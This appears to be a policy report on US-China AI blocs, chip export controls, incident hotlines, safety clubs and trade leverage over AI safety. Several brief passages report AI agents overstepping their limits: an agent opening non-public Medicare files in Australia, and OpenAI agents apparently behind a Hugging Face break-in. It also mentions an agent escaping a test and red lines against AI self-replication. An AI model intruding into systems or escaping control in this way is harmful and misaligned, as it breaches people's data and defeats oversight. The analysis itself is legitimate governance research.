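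An OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government had to wait to be told. Australia is a close American ally and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Cutting its technology ties with China would not have prevented the intrusion. A government cannot close a breach or tell affected patients until it knows about it, so it needs prompt warning from the developer. It would need the same warning if the agent were Chinese, but the warning would then have to pass between rival blocs.

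### What can a bloc contain?

Chip controls cannot stop an individual attack, because it needs so few chips. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal group could make 1,000 attempts with the more expensive model for about $46,000, and would need only rented time on a few data-centre chips. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, so an individual may soon not need to rent chips at all.

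Controls on hardware have more effect on activities that need huge numbers of copies of a model, such as automated research or monitoring an entire population's messages. A bloc with nine times as much compute as its rival can run nine times as many copies of the same model. Improvements in efficiency don't change that ratio, because they help both sides, but they can bring the rival above a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous project needs a million copies and the rival can run 200,000. A method that cut the compute needed per copy by a factor of ten would let the rival run two million.

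| What a bloc wants to withhold | Main barrier | How long it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Skills of a published model | None | It has already failed |
| Skills of an unpublished frontier model | Secrecy and security at the developer | About 4–8 months at recent lags, or no time if someone steals the weights |
| The ability to run far more copies than the rival | Limits on chips and rented compute | Perhaps several years, if smuggling stays limited and the rival's own chips remain scarce |
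| The ability to make the most advanced chips | Limits on chipmaking tools | Until at least 2030, on Pham and Scholten's estimate |

The third row is the least certain because it depends on Chinese chip output and a rental rule only weeks old. A government worried about a rival state's large-scale use of AI can gain more from chip controls than one worried about what a small group could do with a single model. The second government would do better to use the few months it has to repair software, screen orders for dangerous biological materials and prepare hospitals for attacks.

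## Can rivals coordinate on safety when their technology is separated?

Rival blocs would still share some dangers, so they would need ways to warn each other of accidents and perhaps to limit the riskiest uses of AI. The Cold War shows that governments can do this even when they trade very little. In 1963 the Soviet Union bought well under 1 percent of American exports, and CoCom, the Western export-control body, kept it from getting most advanced technology. That summer the two governments set up a hotline and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 they agreed their first limits on long-range missiles.

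### Why the Cold War agreements were possible

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, at a time when either leader could have started a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union later set up a hotline, a pair of teleprinters that cut the delay to minutes. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) notes that the two adversaries could cooperate because both thought a launch caused by a misunderstanding would be devastating.

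Negotiators also chose limits they could check from a distance. Instruments abroad could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake. The two sides could not agree on inspections, so the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers because satellites could count them, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites could not see the warheads inside each missile. The agreement did not limit these, and both sides later added thousands.

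Finally, two governments owned nearly all the weapons. France and China refused to sign the test ban, and both later tested in the atmosphere. But in 1963 France had only recently begun testing and China had no nuclear weapons, so the superpowers could go ahead without them.

| Condition in the Cold War | Situation in AI |
|---|---|
| Both leaders feared the same disaster | They share some fears, but disagree about how serious the danger is |
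| Satellites could count missile launchers | Satellites can find large data centres, but cannot see what the chips are computing |
| Two governments owned nearly all the weapons | Several companies build frontier models, and anyone can download an open-weight one |
| Nuclear warheads had no civilian use | One model can serve both a hospital and a cyberattack |

Sources disagree about how much fear the governments share. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, argues that governments are converging on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. Its evidence includes Chinese technical standards, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and Bessent's statement in May that Washington and Beijing would try to keep the most advanced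 models away from terrorists. But President Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. A harder problem, according to Werbach, is that both governments want some of the dangerous capabilities for themselves, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software.

Training compute is the closest thing AI has to a missile launcher that can be counted. GCSP's article proposes extra scrutiny for models trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a range close to the reference points in South Korean rules and a Chinese framework. But a developer can understate its figure more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. The threshold would also go out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth of that in three years and fall below the threshold. The article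 accepts that governments would have to revise the number.

### Allies that trade freely and still disagree

Close economic ties do not guarantee agreement either. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that 61 countries and blocs accepted, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). China signed it, so on this text France and Japan agreed with Beijing rather than with their main ally. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text did too little about national security.

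The Paris declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, so refusing to sign it is weak evidence of a government's view of catastrophic risks. The allies' rules are better evidence. The European Union imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models. According to GCSP's article, Trump instead ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026 in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and his order rejects compulsory licensing.

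Trade is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety coordination. The 1963 agreements are a clearer example of coordination without trade than the missile limits of 1972, which came during a general thaw in which US-Soviet trade was also growing. Trade may still help, because it gives engineers and officials reasons to meet, lets companies see some of what their foreign customers are doing, and gives each government something to lose if relations break down.

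It can also give people a shared vocabulary, which AI lacks. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. China's early AI regulations mainly controlled information online. China Focus argues that Washington's turn from "safety" to "security" marks a shift from shared risk to competitive advantage. Two governments could both promise "safe AI" when one meant chatbots that comply with information controls and the other meant protection from foreign hackers.

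### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Werbach calls this a signed agreement, but the two governments simply included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The commitment required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and it provides no way to check compliance. Its advantage is that both sides put the same commitment in writing.

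Official cooperation resumed after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the following week that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for AI incidents.

The two governments described even this modest step differently. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. "Super intelligence" is confusing because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, while the administration applies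 it to AI in general. A warning about a "super intelligence incident" could therefore refer to anything from a faulty chatbot to the loss of control that researchers fear most.

The United States and China also want different things from the talks. In September Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". China, meanwhile, is building up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

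Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented compute took effect. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he described the agreement in two ways. In the first, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the second, no "major military operation" starts without a human. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would violate the first version but not the second.

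VOA found no mention of the understanding in the written statements released after the talks. Chinese state media reported a more general position. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on nuclear risks in a joint declaration, but the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

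The leaders may well have agreed on something, but a future Chinese or American general would have no text to consult. Even a written promise would have to define human involvement, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike is involved only formally. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

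Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a broad agreement on it there looks unlikely.

### What would make an incident channel work?

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September has a useful precedent. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Officials on both sides knew what they had to report. The White House has not published a similar definition for AI incidents, although Stan reports that American negotiators had proposed alerts for those serious enough to threaten national security.

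A hotline between governments would also depend on companies quickly discovering and reporting what had happened. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible. Several laws now set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows about 72 hours. If a 72-hour deadline had started when OpenAI identified its agents, it would have expired a week after Hugging Face's disclosure.

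Coordination between developers therefore matters as much as coordination between states. Competing companies are reluctant to tell one another about their failures, and a warning can also help a rival. If Washington told Beijing that an agent had escaped from a test, it would reveal something about what the agent could do and which defences had failed. The 1971 agreement had less of this problem, because news of a warhead accident does not help anyone build a better warhead. Governments could reduce the problem for AI by agreeing in advance on a short form that gives the affected systems, the time and the remedy, but not how the agent got in.

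A crisis channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had cut several military channels the previous August in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. Chinese leaders have thus cut communication to show displeasure, which makes it least reliable in a crisis. An AI channel run by technical staff, with regular tests and no political messages, would be more likely to stay open.

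### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel" for countries that cannot agree on binding limits. Each country makes its own systems safer because that protects its own people, whatever the other does. Talks between them are meant to help both sides find and fix dangerous capabilities, and to let each see what precautions the other takes.

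American and Chinese experts might, for example, compare ways of testing whether a model can help design a new pathogen or evade human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a developer build those capabilities, so Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to have it. The United States followed similar logic with nuclear weapons. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the coded locks that prevent their unauthorised use, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt them.

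Sheehan's balance is harder to apply to AI than to a lock. Nobody can measure AI safety in percentages, and an agent that reliably follows orders is both safer and more useful to an army. Some exchanges avoid this problem. For example, sharing a test that detects a dangerous skill gives away less than sharing a method for making agents more dependable.

The talks do not require trust. Sheehan accepts that American officials could not take a Chinese promise at face value, but he thinks detailed discussion soon reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Without this information, each government is likely to assume that the other has abandoned caution. In the race models described earlier, knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but Sheehan wants the two sides to learn about each other's precautions rather than their capabilities.

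### Should safety be part of a bargain over chips?

Sheehan insists that American negotiators must not trade chips for safety commitments. He argues that safety work is complicated and never finished, so a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly. If Chinese officials want only looser export controls, he would end the talks.

There is a reasonable case for linking the two. Chips are among the most valuable things Washington can offer, and Beijing has little reason to accept intrusive inspections for nothing. Sheehan's objection applies to research, which needs real effort, but less to limits that outsiders can verify, because an inspector can count the processors in a data centre even if the operator is unenthusiastic. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests partly on such a bargain. It promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that renounced nuclear weapons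 and accepted inspections. The pact that Stafford and Trager modelled for AI works in a similar way.

Beijing itself also links safety talks to other disputes. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. Two months later, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments have since negotiated AI alongside trade. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), their officials discussed AI in September during economic and trade consultations, and Bessent, who led the American side on the incident channel, also handles tariffs. Because the same people negotiate both issues, a bargain between them could emerge even if nobody planned one.

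Linking safety to trade has its own risks. If a government can get chips in return for safety measures, it has a motive to delay those measures until chips are offered. Pressure can also backfire. In 1974 Congress tied trade benefits for the Soviet Union to freer emigration, and Moscow rejected the trade deal the following January. The number of Jews allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975. Talks on missiles continued and led to another treaty in 1979, which suggests that keeping the talks separate from trade protected them.

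Chip sales are also hard to reverse, since the processors keep working for years after a safety promise lapses. Rented compute would be a better offer because the supplier can switch it off. Washington could, for instance, license a Chinese developer to rent a large cluster abroad for as long as independent testers had access to the developer's models. The November rule already requires licences for such rentals, so the legal means may exist if the rule survives a challenge.

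Sheehan's rule is therefore sound for warnings and shared test methods, which both sides should want anyway and could lose in a quarrel over chips. It is less convincing for costly limits on training or deployment. Events since May fit this pattern. The dialogue has survived tighter chip controls, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China again promised more cooperation on AI in Shenzhen. But neither government has yet agreed to anything that would slow its own developers.

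### Scientists who kept talking

Unofficial meetings of experts, called Track II dialogues, have continued through several breakdowns in relations between the two governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began one on AI and national security in 2019. It has met 12 times, according to China Focus, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. The participants have also produced a glossary, last updated in January 2026, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side.

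The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, among them copying itself without human approval, helping to build weapons of mass destruction and carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents crossed or came close to crossing the line on cyberattacks, but no institution had the authority to decide whether they had crossed it or to impose a penalty.

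China Focus argues that these contacts lasted because private foundations paid for them. Climate cooperation between the two countries, by contrast, depended on their leaders' support and shrank when Washington withdrew it. The comparison is persuasive, but it also shows the weakness of the scientific channel. Governments have little reason to stop a dialogue that requires nothing of them. American standards officials have no procedure for adopting the glossary's definitions, and Western participants cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is speaking personally or for the state. Private funding doesn't fully protect researchers either, as American scientists' reluctance to work with Chinese partners after the NIH investigations shows.

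These meetings may still have helped prepare for official talks. China Focus' essay said that an official framework for AI cooperation might not emerge under the Trump administration, but one did in May. It is unclear whether the scientists helped bring that about.

### National AI safety institutes

Governments also set up their own testing bodies after the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of these bodies in November 2024. China was not among the founders. In February 2025, several Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, formed a counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network.

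Politics soon changed the Western network's language. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December the network dropped "safety" from its own name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Practical work between allies changed less than the vocabulary, since the British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026.

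That test didn't require Beijing's help because the model's developer had published the weights. Chinese testers cannot examine an unreleased American model in the same way, so under the present separation American officials can learn much more about Chinese AI than Chinese officials can about American AI. Washington could correct part of the imbalance, without selling China any chips, by giving Chinese experts the results of its own safety tests on American models before release. Bessent's proposal to exchange testing practices would be a natural place to start, though American companies would probably resist disclosing weaknesses that a rival could exploit.

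## Does an integrated market help to enforce safety rules?

Exchanging test results can show governments which precautions work, but somebody still has to make developers take those precautions. Trade offers one way to do this without a world government. A country that controls something foreign companies need, such as chips or access to its customers, can provide it only if they follow its safety rules. But open trade also lets companies threaten to move to countries with looser rules.

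### When trade raises standards and when it lowers them

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the hopeful case in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that the European Union regulates much of the world economy without other governments' consent, because global companies often find it cheaper to make one product that meets the EU's strict rules than several versions. When the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide.

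One market's strict safety rules spread to other countries only if the market is too valuable for companies to leave and its regulators are able and willing to enforce the rules. Companies must also be unable to escape them by moving, and must find it costly to treat customers differently in different countries. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $30 million a year outside Europe, where no law requires it. The company will make a separate version for the rest of the world if that costs $5 million, but will sell the European version everywhere if a separate one would cost $100 million.

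Shipping shows the opposite effect, because a shipowner can register a ship in almost any country. Many chose Panama or Liberia, where taxes were low and governments enforced few rules. European governments regained some control in 1982 by agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. An owner can easily change a ship's flag, but this doesn't avoid inspection, because a ship delivering goods to Rotterdam must still enter the port.

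The same distinction applies to AI. If France limits how companies train models, a developer can train in another country. If France limits which models its hospitals may use, the developer must comply or lose those customers. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), Faveri, Shank and colleagues call the search for lenient rules "regulatory venue shopping" and want consistent national rules to prevent it. Companies can also get looser rules without moving, by warning that strict ones will leave a country's industry behind. The French developer Mistral used this argument when it lobbied against EU rules on general-purpose models (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024).

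### What happened to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Both sets of rules apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so companies can't avoid them by relocating.

Researchers disagree about whether the rules will spread. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. The argument that they won't is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving Europeans a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. The argument that they will is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and building a different model for each market would cost too much.

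The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that summer. They promised to assess severe risks before release, protect model weights from theft, report serious incidents, document their models and respect copyright. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

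These signatures look like a Brussels effect, but their timing is evidence against a strong one. The EU mostly gave legal force to things that leading developers already did or had promised to do. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks for severe risks in 2023, and sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised similar frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The newer duties, such as sending documents and incident reports to European officials, are the easiest to confine to Europe.

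Other governments have not copied the Act's most demanding parts either. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. They found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, most of which were due to apply that August. They will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and European politicians feared that the rules would hold back their own industry. Washington was pressing them too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against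 countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A country that supplies the world's chips can therefore use that supply to weaken foreign regulation as well as enforce it.

The postponement was only a partial retreat, since the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force and the same law banned some AI-generated sexual imagery. Companies had not escaped the rules by moving abroad. Of Bradford's conditions, only the regulator's willingness to enforce strict rules had weakened. Companies that had paid to comply on time gained nothing over those that waited, so fewer may prepare early for the next deadline.

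### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. From 1990 its members stopped importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. They later stopped exporting CFCs to those countries, and stopped buying their refrigerators and car air conditioners if these contained CFCs.

Without these trade rules, a country could have gained by staying out of the treaty, because it would have shared the benefits of a healthier ozone layer while selling CFCs to everyone else. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by using CFCs and earns $500 million by exporting goods that contain them. If treaty members buy a tenth of those exports, staying out costs the country only $50 million in lost sales, so it stays out, but if they buy half, the loss is $250 million and it joins. Joining becomes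 the better choice once members buy more than a fifth of its exports. Each new member also increases the pressure on the countries still outside.

South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992. Richer members also helped by setting up a fund to cover developing countries' costs, after which China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. American chemical companies also supported the treaty, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests that they did so partly because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same limits.

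AI lacks some of the conditions that made this possible. Chemical companies developed affordable substitutes for CFCs, but a country that gives up frontier AI has no equivalent substitute. Ozone damage also depended on total emissions, so a small country that stayed out did little harm. But one dangerous AI system could do enormous harm even if it came from a country with a tiny share of the market.

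### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for inspections, so its leverage came from supply rather than demand. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today, partly because of control over supply. In the mid-1970s the United States persuaded South Korea not to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for bombs, partly by threatening to withhold finance for a civilian reactor. South Korea also relied on American troops for its defence, which probably mattered at least as much.

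The system failed when countries stayed outside it, deceived inspectors or left. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq was a member, but inspectors mainly visited the sites it had declared, and they discovered its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

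Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a similar bargain for AI, which they call "NPT+". Countries that agreed not to develop the most dangerous systems could use them online, without receiving the weights. This would avoid the Indian problem, since a supplier can switch off online access more easily than it can take back a reactor.

However, the nuclear treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and an AI version would probably do the same for the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also point out that great powers have not accepted inspections as intrusive as those they require of others. American and Soviet inspectors did visit each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, but that was a separate agreement between equals. An AI version of the nuclear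 treaty could therefore keep the number of frontier developers small without slowing the race between the United States and China.

### Can chipmakers check how buyers use chips?

So few companies can make advanced AI chips that sellers could require every buyer to accept checks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agreement, based on such checks, between the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips. Hardware would report its computing to an international agency, and members would restrict sales of high-end chips to countries outside the agreement.

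Checking a chip's location is easier than checking its use. In a "ping" test, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away.

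In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how chips are used. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and the developer would keep records of the process. An inspector would then rerun short stretches of the training to see whether they produced the same snapshots.

| Check | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statement by the buyer | Where the buyer claims the chips are | The buyer may lie |
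| Visit to the data centre | Which chips are there that day | With enough warning, the buyer can rearrange them |
| Ping test | The area a chip must be in | It cannot separate neighbouring cities such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen, or find a chip that stays offline |
| Training snapshots | Whether a training run broke an agreed limit | It is still a research proposal, and a permitted run can produce a dangerous model |

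The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. But shortly before its chief executive testified to Congress in December, the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology, as The Standard reported. This suggests that Nvidia thinks the technology can work.

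The bill itself may not achieve much. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of checking whether chips had been diverted. The department could choose pings, inspections or company statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text mentions "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, which could give smugglers time to move chips. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording does leave that gap. Eastland reports that negotiators have since changed the bill very little, though it is not yet law.

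This bill and the November rule on rented compute restrict which countries and companies can use American chips. Neither deals with the safety of AI models, so a buyer in an approved country can pass a location check while training a dangerous model.

### Why chip controls lose their power

Chip checks are a condition of sale, so they work only while buyers need the seller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise says that monitoring is feasible largely because advanced chipmaking is complex and centralised today. The agreement it proposes would ban research into new ways of making untracked chips.

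Suppose a Chinese developer could replace American chips with local ones a third as good at the same price. Losing the American supply would reduce its compute by two-thirds. If it dislikes inspections as much as losing a quarter of its compute, it will accept them to keep the American chips. Once the local chips are 80 percent as good, losing the American supply would reduce its compute by only a fifth, so it will refuse inspections.

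Export controls bring that second situation closer by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. The prospect of tracking may do so too, because a government that suspects foreign hardware could be used to spy on its owners has another reason to pay for domestic hardware. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that there were any.

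The United States could preserve its influence by offering chips to any buyer that accepted checks, but that would give Chinese companies more compute. Keeping China dependent helps safety only if the two governments agree on a rule worth enforcing before Chinese substitutes become good enough. If they never agree, the United States will have given up part of its lead without improving safety.

Once two complete chip industries existed, no supplier could stop the world's most dangerous projects by halting deliveries. Each bloc could still monitor its own chips, and the two could agree to inspect each other, but neither could punish the other for cheating by cutting off its supply. They would also compete for customers in other countries, so if American sellers required intrusive checks and Chinese sellers did not, some buyers would choose Chinese chips, and American companies would press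 Washington to drop the checks. Trager and colleagues describe a remedy from existing export-control groups, whose members agree not to supply goods that another member has refused to sell, but in this case two rival blocs would have to make that promise to each other.

### Safety clubs

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose laws and regulators met minimum standards for civilian AI. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. National regulators would inspect companies, so leading developers would not have to open their laboratories to foreign officials. The standards could require licences for large training runs and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

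In the stricter version, a country could gain certification only by writing these trade bans into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, instead of depending on governments being willing to punish an important partner. The proposal acknowledges the danger that one major market could leave and set off a series of departures. The Montreal example shows that each remaining country loses less by leaving as members' share of the market shrinks.

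Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, want democracies to form a similar coalition. They think that controls on chips have gained time but cannot last, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. They would instead block uncertified AI services from members' markets. Digital receipts that nobody could alter would prove which version of a model had done a task. This would stop a company from getting one model certified and then selling another, but it would not show that the certified model was safe, which testers still cannot establish reliably.

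Clubs of this kind influence outsiders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives two examples. Countries refuse flights from places that lack certification under international aviation rules, and many non-members follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. But Iran and North Korea have spent years on the task force's blacklist without meeting its demands. Exclusion works poorly on a government that thinks the forbidden activity is essential to its security, and both Washington and Beijing may think that about frontier AI.

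A club without one of the leading developers would still reduce some risk. Suppose the United States and China each have a 10 percent chance of causing an AI disaster, so the chance of at least one is 19 percent. If a club lowers only the American risk to 2 percent, the total falls to about 12 percent. If both join and each lowers its risk to 2 percent, it falls to about 4 percent. The smaller club therefore provides about half the benefit, as long as excluding China does not make Chinese developers less careful.

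A ban on Chinese chatbots alone would also be unlikely to make China join, because China would lose little and the club's members could not stop people from downloading open-weight models. Trager and colleagues propose a much broader ban, under which members would have to refuse a Chinese carmaker's cars if it had designed them with uncertified AI. That would put real pressure on Beijing, but if it still refused to join, the club could end up close to full decoupling. A club without the United States would have a different weakness, because American companies design most of the chips it would need to withhold, and Washington could threaten its members with tariffs.

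Another drawback of certifying countries is that a Chinese developer that met every safety standard could not sell to club members if its government stayed out. Certifying individual companies would let that developer sell to them and give other Chinese companies a reason to meet the standards, but the club's inspectors would need the Chinese government's permission to visit.

Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries and expanding it. A rival would be more likely to join if the founders published their standards and promised to admit any country that met them. Pax Silica, by contrast, commits its members to protecting their technology and has no safety standard that China could meet to join.

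## What do blocs mean for smaller countries and the balance of power?

Most countries would enter a technology bloc as customers. They build no frontier models and make no advanced chips, so the terms they get depend on whether they can turn to another seller. Suppose an AI service is worth $100 million a year to a country. It costs an American company $40 million a year to provide, and a Chinese company offers an equally good service for $60 million. The American company can then charge about $60 million at most. If the country joins a bloc that forbids the Chinese service, the American company can charge almost $100 million. It could also ask for minerals, land or the country's vote on technical standards.

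Smaller countries therefore have good reason to avoid choosing a side, and they may need different things from each. Shkurti Özdemir (2026) argues in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* that WAICO and Pax Silica recruit from different levels of the same supply chain, so their members are not really rival ideological camps.

### Kazakhstan joins both groupings

Kazakhstan, which joined both groupings in the summer of 2026, relies on oil for about half of its exports. Its government wants AI to become an export industry too, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

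American companies supply the most valuable parts of Kazakhstan's AI infrastructure. Both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips. In June the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The AI minister says the site will hold 100,000 processors and the planned investment is $10 billion. That is about nine times the country's IT exports in 2025, which The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) puts at $1.1 billion.

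China's contribution is harder to measure in money. The Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan launch AlemLLM, a national language model. Kazakhstan also hopes to help write international standards through WAICO, and has offered to host the organisation's first meeting and its Central Asian office. Amazon and a Chinese operator both expect to enter Kazakhstan's satellite internet market in 2027, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan seeks higher oil output capacity estimate*.

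Much of this is still a plan, and the government expects to open the first 186 megawatts at Ekibastuz in 2027. But Firebird's local company signed a further agreement on 2 October, eleven weeks after Kazakhstan joined WAICO, so dual membership had not driven the investor away.

The main drawback for Kazakhstan has been its dependence on American approval. Its first supercomputer opened late because it had to wait for an American export licence. That happened before either grouping existed, but joining both has not removed the risk. The American rule of November 2026 also restricts an obvious business for a connector country, renting compute to Chinese companies. If the new data centre rented them a significant amount, its suppliers would need an American licence.

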